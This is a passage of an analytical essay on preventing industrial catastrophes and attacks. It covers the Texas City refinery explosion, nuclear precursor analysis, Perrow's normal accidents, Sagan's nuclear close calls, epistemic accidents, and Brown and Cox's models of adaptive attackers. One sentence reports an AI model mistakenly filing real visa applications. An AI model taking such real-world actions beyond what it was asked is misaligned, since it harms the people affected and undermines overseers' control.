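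Showing that a tool works takes far more data. Imagine two equally large groups of plants. Those without audits have a catastrophe once in 10,000 years, and audits halve that rate in the other group. The audited plants would then have a third of all the catastrophes, instead of the half one would expect if audits did nothing. For an 80 percent chance of telling a third from a half, with the usual 5 percent two-sided test, the number of catastrophes needed in both groups together is

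[(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔)) ÷ (½ − ⅓)]² ≈ 68

The two groups together have 1.5 catastrophes for every 10,000 plant-years observed in each group, so each group needs roughly 450,000 plant-years. An industry of 10,000 plants would take about 90 years to finish the experiment and would have 68 catastrophes in that time. If the harm were instead an injury that each workplace suffers once a year on average, a one-year study would need only 45 workplaces in each group.

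A government that waited for this kind of proof would never adopt a rule to prevent catastrophes. Governments have to rely on evidence about causes instead, and they can easily pick the wrong evidence.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

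The previous July, the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injuries were falling. OSHA's inspectors also concentrated on sites with high injury rates, so they gave less attention to plants like this one.

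Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Suppose a plant has 20 injuries a year and a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year. If that chance doubles, the injury count in a typical year does not change.

Other figures at Texas City gave a much better picture of the danger of a major accident. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks from pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety tasks completed on time fell from 95 to 79 percent, and the manager in charge said the decline followed a decision to stop counting these tasks towards bonuses. Audits and surveys had identified deep problems, and the site's 2005 safety plan listed "Texas City kills someone" within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. The investigators described management's typical response as "too little, too late".

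The reporting system also worked poorly. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and operators did not report this. The same stack had released flammable vapour eight times before, and BP had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. The refinery had a "Just Culture" policy, but its purpose was to make sure managers disciplined people who broke rules, and some staff feared retaliation for reporting problems.

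The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of warning signs the *normalization of deviance*. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers face the same pressures, and that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. They draw on the Challenger space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. These cases show that such catastrophes can happen, but not how often, because there is no comparison group of similar organisations that normalised deviance and had no disaster.

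Texas City is a strong argument against judging a plant's safety by its injuries, but small failures can still be useful evidence. A hydrocarbon leak, unlike a sprained ankle, can start an explosion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the industry published a standard in 2010 for tracking process safety directly. The standard has four tiers of indicators, two suitable for nationwide public reporting and two for use inside each plant.

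### Estimating meltdowns from partial failures

Nuclear regulators go further and calculate how close each failure came to disaster. This method, called *precursor analysis*, is a form of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates risk by listing the ways a system can fail and multiplying the probability of each by its consequences. The NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

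Suppose a reactor has two backup diesel generators, and an inspector discovers that one has been broken for three months. Nothing happened, because the electricity grid never failed. The analyst works out how likely a meltdown was during that time:

- A long grid failure happens once in 25 years, so the chance in three months was 1 in 100.
- The remaining generator fails 1 time in 50.
- The crew then fails to restore power in time in 1 case out of 10.

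Multiplying these gives 2 in 100,000, which is fifty times the chance with both generators working. The NRC treats such a fault as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. Adding up the results for all reactors gives a measure of the industry's risk that doesn't require a meltdown to have happened.

In 2024, reactor owners filed 165 event reports, and the NRC's analysts examined 24 of them closely. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts ten precursors for the year. One was a failed generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The owner had not reported it, but an inspection found it, so inspection filled a gap in reporting.

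The method lets analysts study moderately rare events instead of very rare ones, but the worst precursors are still too rare for good statistics. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. If chance produced two serious precursors in a decade, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one every forty years to seven every ten years. There would probably be no significant upward trend even if oversight had become somewhat worse, so Hunter's reading of the lack of one as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective is too strong.

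The estimates also depend on someone finding the fault and on the analyst knowing which other failures would turn it into a meltdown. The remaining defences must fail independently of the broken one, or the analyst must know how they are linked. For example, if the first generator failed because of bad fuel, the second may have the same fuel. If that makes its chance of failing 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50, the risk is ten times the original estimate.

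Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, raises the more fundamental objection that a system can fail even when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced an expected false signal as they unfolded, and its software, following its instructions, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. No component failed, so an analyst could not have calculated the risk of this crash by multiplying component failure rates. Leveson also points out that the calculation assumes random failures, but software and people do not fail at random.

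These objections matter more for AI than for diesel generators, for which there are decades of test results. When an Anthropic model filed real visa applications by mistake, nobody could calculate how close the episode came to a catastrophe, because there is no agreed list of the further failures a catastrophe would have required, let alone a probability for each.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a reason to doubt that anyone could complete such a list for some technologies. The argument has three premises.

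In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. If a plant has 1,000 parts, each out of order one day in 1,000, any particular three are all out of order only one day in a billion. But the plant has 166 million such sets of three, and on about 8 percent of days at least three parts are out of order at once. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check all 166 million beforehand to find the dangerous ones. At Three Mile Island, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag hanging over a warning light and a relief valve that stuck open combined to confuse the operators.

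Some systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) contrasts this with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of its sociology department would not immediately bring down physics.

Perrow's last premise is that complexity and tight coupling require conflicting ways of running an organisation. In a complex system, operators must be free to investigate and improvise, because they will face problems for which nobody has written a procedure. But tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so it requires central control and operators drilled to obey. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, so a system with both properties would occasionally have a disastrous accident however good its managers were. An extra safety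 device might even make things worse by adding complexity.

Even if all of this is true, such accidents could be rare. As Downer notes, "normal" here means inevitable rather than common. An accident with a yearly chance of one in a million is inevitable if people wait long enough, but most people would accept that risk in return for large benefits. Perrow also did not count Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, so even under his theory, better management could prevent many accidents.

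Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful example, because a working system for sharing near misses might have prevented the accident. In 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling by mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

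### The reply from high-reliability researchers

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The group mainly disputed the premise about conflicting demands. On a carrier, officers give the orders during routine work, but in a dangerous moment even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Long training gives people the same priorities, so they can act on their own without working against one another. Backup equipment and checks by a second person catch many of the remaining mistakes.

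Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into general principles. Staff should be preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, attentive to daily operations, able to recover from surprises, and willing to defer to whoever knows most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes similar norms for AI safety researchers, backed by public audits and outside criticism.

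Texas City lacked almost exactly what these principles call for. But the evidence for them comes from organisations that get constant practice. An aircraft carrier can land a hundred aircraft in a day, so its crew sees many small errors and quickly learns which habits work. Reactor operators can't practise on real meltdowns, and simulators include only the emergencies that their designers thought of. The Berkeley researchers also chose their organisations for their good records, so it is hard to tell how many others followed the same principles and failed.

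### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no accidental nuclear war had happened. If high-reliability theory was right, the archives should have shown careful organisations that had reliable backups and learned quickly from their mistakes.

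Sagan found a long series of close calls instead. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had run a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

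In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air there as a backup, to confirm that the radar was still standing. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber. That would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so the backup had created a new way for a war to begin by accident.

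Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He added that organisations often failed to learn from close calls because officials wanted to avoid blame and kept the details secret.

Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that all these events stopped short of disaster, sometimes because an alert person stepped in. We cannot tell from the record how much of this was skill. Seventy-seven years without an accidental nuclear war between Washington and Moscow is still consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 4 percent. But Sagan showed that dangerous failures were more common than the clean record suggested, and that some safety measures caused them. This is good evidence that having many backups and no disasters is not enough reason to trust an organisation.

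### Epistemic accidents

High-reliability researchers and Perrow both mostly assume that engineers understand the individual parts. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to prevent this. Metal straps divided it into small panels, so that a crack would open one flap and let the air out gently. Engineers tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as they expected in the aircraft's lifetime, and it developed no major cracks.

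But their test fuselage was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air, which had entered gaps left by poor gluing and corroded the metal. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and suddenly joined into a single crack too long for the straps to stop. The engineers had believed that no such crack could grow to a dangerous length between inspections.

Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, an accident caused by a false technical belief that people had good reasons to hold. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the engineers had also relied on that belief to decide what to test. Such accidents are more likely with innovative technology, and they are likely to happen again because every copy of the design contains the same mistake.

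The American crash investigators put more of the blame on the airline's maintenance, and Downer accepts that people may disagree about this case. His wider argument does not depend on it. Every test leaves something out, so some reasonable beliefs about a new machine will be wrong. Nobody knows how many accidents begin this way, and Downer does not claim that most do. The Brumadinho dam collapse clearly did not, since the dam's engineers had calculated that it fell short of the safety standard and certified it anyway.

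AI developers are much more exposed to epistemic accidents than aircraft makers. They change their designs quickly, and their testers look for dangers they have already imagined. A mistaken belief about one model could also affect millions of running copies at once, so other accidents may happen before anyone can learn from the first.

### What the theories imply for the four tools

| Tool | High-reliability researchers | Perrow | Downer |
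|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Check whether staff look for trouble and can stop work | Examine how parts interact, since checking them singly misses the danger | Expect some audits to confirm that a plant meets a mistaken standard |
| Accountability | Spare people who report honest mistakes | Hold the people who chose the system responsible, more than its operators | Do not rely on negligence, since the mistaken belief was reasonable |
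| Disclosure | Collect every small failure and act on it | Learn how often odd combinations occur, because the same one seldom returns | Tell everyone with the same design immediately |
| Standards | Require training, drills and backups | Require simpler designs with more slack | Prefer proven designs and introduce changes slowly |

The table applies each theory to some tools that its proponents did not discuss. The theories differ most on backups. High-reliability researchers want more of them, while Perrow and Sagan warn that they add complexity and can make people overconfident. A sensible auditor would ask what could disable each backup along with the equipment it protects, and what new accident the backup makes possible.

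If people can cause an epistemic accident while acting reasonably, a negligence rule will not hold them liable, so they will have no financial reason to be wary of novelty. Strict liability would give them that reason, provided they could pay for the harm.

Disclosure has the strongest support overall. Only Perrow gives a reason to expect little from it, and the Davis-Besse warning counts against his view. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air a few months apart because of the same weakness in the fuselage. The first wreck had fallen into the sea, and investigators had not worked out the cause before the second crash. Once the cause was known, aircraft makers changed their designs.

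### Limiting the technology itself

Learning from the first accident is acceptable if it kills 35 people but not if it could kill a million. Even if each plant had only a one-in-a-million chance per year of such an accident, the expected toll would be one death per plant per year. Showing from experience alone that the chance is no higher would take about three million plant-years without a catastrophe. Regulators can allow such a technology only if they understand the design well enough to be confident without that experience, or if they limit it so that a failure cannot do so much harm.

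Perrow proposed abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting genetic engineering and some shipping, and tolerating chemical plants and aviation while improving them. His judgement on nuclear power looks too harsh. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than reactor accidents have, and abandoning a technology doesn't make people safer if they replace it with something worse. Perrow's approach of weighing a technology's worst accident against its benefits and the alternatives is more useful than his specific recommendations.

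The case for limits is strongest when the first serious failure could be the catastrophe, smaller failures give little warning, and nobody can explain why the design is safe. Leveson thinks the last condition holds for AI in nuclear command systems, and she would keep AI out of them. She credits the lack of accidental nuclear detonations largely to conservative engineering, which relied on simple mechanical devices and avoided software where possible.

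A limit can also be much narrower than a ban. A company can store less of a poisonous chemical, keep offices away from the equipment, or release a new AI model to a few users before giving it to millions. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composites, despite the obvious advantages, because they had decades of experience with how aluminium fails. Such caution delays benefits, and as Downer observes, people who insisted on knowing everything first would never fly.

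Limits need inspectors too, but they are easier to check. At Bhopal, an outsider would have struggled to judge whether the staff understood the dangers of water in the tank, but anyone with access to the site could have measured whether the tank held 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate or one.

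## How preventing accidents differs from preventing attacks

If the tank at Bhopal had held one tonne of methyl isocyanate instead of 40, far less gas could have escaped, whether the water entered through careless washing or sabotage. Confidential reporting schemes, by contrast, depend on people wanting to prevent harm. Pilots report near misses because they want to avoid the next one, but a hijacker would not report a planned attack.

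Engineers devised most formal methods of risk analysis with accidents in mind. According to IRGC's *Comparing Methods for Terrorism Risk Assessment with Methods in Cyber Security* (2015), a workshop report from a risk-policy institute, fault trees and similar tools grew out of worries about nuclear power in the 1970s, and the early work did not consider intelligent enemies. The case for treating attacks separately has five premises, some much stronger than others: attackers choose and adapt, operators do not want accidents, deterrence works on malice but not on mistakes, safety information can help an attacker, and accidents leave more data than attacks.

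### Attackers choose and adapt

An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who observes defences and changes plans in response. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) put terrorists and hostile states in this category and contrast them with natural and engineering hazards.

An attacker's ability to choose when to act can greatly increase the danger. Heinz Wipf, an air navigation consultant, analyses the example of a rescue helicopter in a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). The helicopter flies in poor visibility and has only satellite signals to navigate by. A typical flight lasts about 56 minutes, and losing the signal is most dangerous during the 10 seconds of takeoff and the 30 seconds of landing. If a faulty transmitter causes a moment of interference at a random point in the flight, the chance that it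 falls within those 40 seconds is about 1.2 percent. Someone with a jammer can wait for the landing, so an analyst who applied the figure for random interference to jamming could underestimate the danger about eightyfold.

Real attackers are not completely free to choose their methods. Wipf points out that a stronger jamming signal is easier to detect, so an attacker who wants a greater effect must accept a higher risk of getting caught. Many attackers also copy old methods or bungle new ones. Operators adapt to oversight too, for example by running a factory's filters only on inspection days.

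Preventing attacks differs in kind from preventing accidents because an attacker, unlike a factory's owner, has a reason to make a rusty valve fail on a night when the wind blows towards the town. Even a clumsy attacker will tend to look for the weak point. This difference can change where a government should spend its money.

### Brown and Cox's two plans

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the national laboratories offered it probabilistic risk assessment, which had come from the nuclear industry. The usual version multiplies three numbers:

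Risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences if it does

Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect an attack does not differ fundamentally from an engineering failure. Brown and Cox answered with an example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

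Suppose a terrorist group can carry out plan A against one port or plan B against another, but lacks the resources for both. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. Without protection, a successful attack on either port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would cut the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths to 200,000 at whichever port is attacked. The group wants its attack to succeed and does not care how many people it kills.

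If the group knows only what the defender knows, it will choose B. Protecting B heavily then saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Protecting both lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000, or 480,000, so the defender should put everything into B.

Now suppose the group can find out beforehand whether B will work, perhaps by sending someone to test the security. There is a 60 percent chance that the answer is yes, and the group then attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise it turns to A, which still has a 30 percent chance. Protecting only B saves 540,000 lives, as before, but splitting the defence now saves

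0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's estimates of 30 and 60 percent were correct. The error was to assume that the group would act on them when it could get better ones. Splitting is better here if plan A has more than about a 19 percent chance of success.

The result depends on how much the group can learn. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research, which would move the estimate for B to 40 or 80 percent and the estimate for A to 25 or 35 percent. B then looks like the better target whatever the research finds, so the group always attacks B and the defender should concentrate on defending B.

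Splitting becomes much more attractive if the group can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. With B heavily protected, an attack on B would kill 60,000 people on average and an attack on A would kill 300,000, so the group attacks A. It doesn't need to research whether the plans will work.

| The attacker | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender protects both |
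|---|---|---|
| Knows only what the defender knows, and wants any success | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Can learn whether B will work, and wants any success | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Can see the defences, and wants the most deaths | 300,000 | 120,000 |

A defender who does not know which kind of attacker to expect could compare the worst figure in each column. The worst outcome is 300,000 deaths if only B is protected and 144,000 if both are, so splitting is better by this rule. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of planning, which they call robust optimization. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, an appendix to a review of the department's bioterrorism work, similarly looks for the set of biodefence investments that minimises the maximum risk.

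The rule does worse if the attacker turns out to know no more than the defender, because splitting then leads to 60,000 more deaths than protecting B alone. A government that always prepared for the worst case could also spend heavily on defending against attacks that nobody can carry out.

### When attackers read the ranking

An official protecting many targets will probably want a list of possible attacks ranked by likelihood. Brown and Cox show that such a list can become wrong if the attacker sees it. Suppose experts rank five attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two that the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

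A different attacker, who doesn't know which attack would work, might trust the experts' list and choose the attack they ranked most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack would then be the one that happens, even if the experts had ordered the list at random.

This does not happen with machinery. If an engineer publishes a list of the valves most likely to fail, those valves will keep failing at the same rates until somebody repairs them. Keeping a ranking secret would prevent attackers from using it, but the simple method would still fail, as it does in the example of the two ports, where the group never sees the defender's analysis.

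### The defence of probabilistic methods

The dispute goes back to a bioterrorism risk assessment that DHS completed in 2006. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed it. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) lists needless complexity and a failure to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries among the assessment's shortcomings. The committee's report advised DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries and discussed the use of red teams, people who play the attacker and try to win.

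Ezell and colleagues had a reasonable case. They made the modest claim that expected consequences are "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that Brown and Cox's toy examples did not show that other methods could handle a real national assessment.

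Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one small counterexample can refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot take account of knowledge that only the attackers have. Both replies are correct, but the official still has to divide a budget. An official who splits the money between two ports is acting as though an attack on either is a serious possibility, and it is usually better to write that assumption down where others can criticise it.

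Brown and Cox also multiply probabilities in their own calculation, but unlike the method they criticize, theirs includes a step in which the group learns something and then decides. They accept that whether probabilistic assessment is useful "depends on how it is done", so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. An analyst can treat the terrorists' choice as an uncertainty, like the weather, or as a decision that the terrorists make. Merrick and Parnell found that it is hard to estimate directly how likely each choice is, particularly because the terrorists may respond to the screening. Methods that model the decision break this judgement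 into smaller ones, and they show the risk moving elsewhere when the defender tightens one route.

One weakness of standard game theory is that it usually assumes each side knows the other's aims and options. *Adversarial risk analysis* drops this assumption, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker wants and believes, and uses these to work out what the attacker is likely to do.

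Reinhardt and Jha argue in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis* that the well-known failures of probabilistic assessment in security come from poor practice, and that the rival methods all approximate one ideal, in which the analyst assigns probabilities to everything uncertain about the adversary. This is probably right in theory. In practice, the ideal requires probabilities for the attacker's aims, knowledge, abilities and way of making decisions. The same mathematics applies to accidents and attacks, but the probabilities are much harder to estimate for attacks. Engineers can test a thousand diesel generators to learn how often they fail, but they can't run comparable tests on terrorist groups.

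### The operator's interests

The second premise is that an operator does not want an accident. A regulator can therefore ask a nuclear utility for its fault records and expect them to be largely accurate, and utilities can lend one another engineers to look for problems. Governments cannot make such arrangements with terrorist groups.

In another chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers suggest picturing each party's aims as an arrow. Two parties who want exactly the same thing have arrows at 0 degrees to each other. Once the angle passes 90 degrees, one party can reach its goal only by harming the other's. A terrorist's arrow points almost directly away from the public's. The managers at Bhopal did not want a gas leak, but they wanted to save money on coolant and steel, so the angle between their arrow and the public's was well above zero. On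 this picture, operators and attackers differ in degree, although the difference between a cost-cutting manager and a terrorist is very large.

Operators usually want to avoid attacks as well as accidents. A government worried about someone blowing up a chemical plant deals mostly with the company that owns the plant. The attacker is outside the regulator's reach, but all four institutional tools can still work on the company. For example, an auditor can check the fences and the staff list, and a licence can require the company to report thefts.

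The company may spend too little on security, as it does on safety, because outsiders bear most of the harm. Brown and Cox see the same problem in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which the United States adopted after 2001 and under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. They argue that the act weakens owners' incentive to make their plants harder to damage, another case of moral hazard, and that this may leave attackers with more attractive targets.

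Audits need more changes than liability does to work against attacks. An auditor who checks a plant against a fixed list will find most of the ordinary faults on it. But a saboteur, unlike corrosion, might switch to an item that the list leaves out. A security audit therefore needs something like a red team that is free to try whatever the standard overlooked.

### Deterrence and care

Richard Danzig gives the best-known version of the third premise in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. The American military justifies pursuing superior technology partly by saying that it deters enemies. Danzig answers that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". The threat of retaliation may stop a rival from releasing a pathogen on purpose, but it won't prevent an accidental leak from the rival's laboratory.

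Danzig thinks the pursuit of superiority may even make accidents more likely, because other countries soon copy a new technology and may have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. He therefore wants the military to shift some effort from preparing for malice to planning for accidents, and to work with opponents on shared controls and reporting.

Danzig's claim is too strong as a general statement about punishment. A penalty cannot deter an operator from misreading a gauge, because nobody decides to misread one. But penalties can influence earlier decisions, such as whether to repair the gauge and how many hours the operator works in a week, which is why Shavell could treat liability as an incentive for care. In American workplaces, inspections backed by fines seem to have cut injuries somewhat, which is further evidence that penalties can influence such decisions.

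Penalties also fail to deter some attackers. A person who expects to die in the attack has nothing left for a court to take, like Shavell's judgment-proof company. Governments can still deter such a person by making the attack likely to fail.

Suppose an attacker values success three times as much as they fear failure. The attack is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 25 percent. Better locks that cut the chance from 60 to 30 percent halve the expected harm, but the attacker still goes ahead. A further cut to 20 percent stops the attack. By contrast, safety valves that cut the chance of an accident from 30 to 20 percent would reduce the expected harm by only a third.

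Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so even a dummy camera can put off a burglar, whereas a dummy relief valve does nothing to prevent an accident. Brown and Cox note that this sort of deterrence has no role in assessing the safety of engineered systems. Penalties can influence both careless operators and attackers, to different degrees, but only attackers respond to how strong a defence looks. Attackers may also move to another target, in which case a government that counts only the protected site will overstate the benefit.

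### Safety information in the wrong hands

The 1977 warning about a sticking relief valve might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island if it had arrived in time, but a saboteur could also have learned from it which valve to jam. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that safety researchers try to be as open as possible, while security researchers may have to keep their results confidential.

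Suppose that publishing a plant's weaknesses would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, because engineers elsewhere would suggest repairs. Publication would also raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If an attack and an accident would do equal harm, publication is worthwhile. But an attacker can choose the moment when an attack would do the most harm. If an attack would kill three times as many people as an accident, publication would cause more expected deaths than it prevented, and the plant should keep the details private.

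In practice, such figures are guesses, and people who prefer secrecy can easily exaggerate how much an attacker would gain. Attackers may already know about the weakness, or may lack the skill to use it. Secrecy can also do harm during an attack, because a hospital needs to know which poison it is treating whether the release was deliberate or accidental.

It is usually possible to publish some safety information and withhold the rest. Residents near a chemical plant mainly need to know that a toxic gas is there and what to do if it escapes, and this information does little to help an attacker cause a release. The exact position of an unguarded valve would help an attacker more, but the people who need to know it are other operators with the same design, and a regulator can tell them privately. The conflict between openness and secrecy therefore varies in degree, and it is greatest for faults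 that many plants share and cannot repair quickly.

Brown and Cox suggest that giving attackers better information can sometimes reduce the threat. In their example, a group that could discover whether each of its two plans would work would have a 28 percent chance of finding that neither would, and would then attack nobody. They describe this as the case with the lowest risk to the defender, but the attacks the group gives up would have failed anyway. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60 percent when the group can learn nothing to 72 percent when it has this information, so the information makes the public less safe. Their broader suggestion, that a defender should publicise real strengths, is sounder because it may discourage attacks that would have worked.

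### Data from past attacks

Blokland and Reniers argue that accidents repeat themselves in different places, which gives analysts plenty of statistics, whereas attackers keep inventing new methods. This is true of pipe leaks and falls from ladders, but catastrophes are too rare to provide many statistics. Some attacks, meanwhile, are so common that companies defending computer networks can collect data on intrusion attempts every day.

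The quantity of data therefore differs only in degree, and sometimes in the unexpected direction. A more lasting problem is that a record of past attacks depends on the attackers' earlier choices. Brown and Cox invent a set of records to show this, here with the two kinds of attack labelled X and Y:

| Attackers | X succeeded | Y succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
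| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y works better than X for both groups of attackers. X has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that X is about four times as likely to succeed and will guard against it. If those defences push attackers from X to Y, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

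Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can also occur in safety data. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have the most deaths even if it treats every type of patient better than other hospitals do. An analyst can correct for this by comparing patients who are equally ill. The defender has a harder job because the attackers may know which of them are elite while the defender does not. The attackers can also switch methods as soon as the defender acts on the figures.

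A forecast based on past records can also look better than it is. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of an American military programme for predicting political crises that aimed for 80 percent accuracy. The evaluator found that a crude model could come close to this target using past events and facts such as a country's population and whether it had mountains. A model that uses only past events will miss every new conflict. Likewise, a forecaster who says every year that a given reactor will not melt down will almost always be right but will never give a useful warning.

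### Leveson's single control problem

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised multiplying failure rates, rejects much of the case for separate methods for preventing accidents and attacks. Her chapter in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* defines safety as freedom from losses, whatever causes them. An explosion at a chemical plant does the same damage whether or not someone intended it. She therefore argues that designers should identify the dangerous states of a system and add controls that keep it out of them.

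Her method starts with the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part, and asks which commands would be dangerous if given, omitted or mistimed. Finally, the analyst looks for possible reasons for each dangerous command.

Leveson uses the automatic brakes of an airliner as an example. In one dangerous event, the brakes do not come on after landing, which might happen because the computer wrongly registers the aircraft as still in the air. The wheels could be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, or a sensor could have failed. Identifying these causes is the last stage of the analysis. To include security, the analyst adds a few more causes at this stage, such as someone feeding the computer a false wheel speed or blocking the true one. The earlier stages are the same for accidents and attacks.

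Leveson also discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by making them spin too fast. In principle, an honest programming error could have made the control software give the same dangerous command. She says a mechanical speed limiter would have been one of the most effective protections in both cases.

A limiter prevents excessive speed whether a fault or an attack caused the software to command it, which is a strong argument for designing safety and security together. Leveson reports that around a hundred comparisons with older methods, some by companies on their own systems, all favoured her approach. However, she developed the approach herself, and she does not say in the chapter how many accidents or attacks it has prevented.

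Leveson's claim that intention is "not very important" goes too far. An earlier version of Stuxnet was built to damage the centrifuges by closing valves and raising the gas pressure inside them, which a speed limiter would not have stopped. An analyst can add pressure to the list of dangerous states, and a good one would have included it from the start. But few operators can afford to control every dangerous state equally well, and to choose among them they need some idea of how an opponent would respond to the gaps. Leveson's method is very good at finding ways a system can fail, but intention matters a great deal when deciding how to divide a limited budget among them, which is the problem Brown and Cox address.

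Intention also affects how much protection a backup gives. Someone who gets into the control room to disable one safety device may also be able to reach its backup. An analyst can treat the intruder like the bad fuel that stops both generators, but the intruder is worse because the intruder may know that both devices have to fail.

### Measures that work against both

The measures that carry over most easily are those that limit the damage once something has gone wrong.

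- **Smaller stocks.** These limit any release, whoever causes it. If the plant then needs more deliveries, however, both crashes and hijackings on the road become more likely.
- **Containment.** A sealed building holds back gas or germs from a broken pipe and from a sabotaged one, as long as the saboteur has not damaged the building too.
- **Distance.** Offices far from a refinery's dangerous equipment protect staff from any explosion there.
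- **Separated backups.** Two emergency generators in different buildings are safer from a fire or a flood as well as from an intruder.
- **Emergency response.** Doctors, antidotes and evacuation plans are useful after any release. Planners who have attacks in mind also need to consider several releases at once, or a second one aimed at the rescuers.

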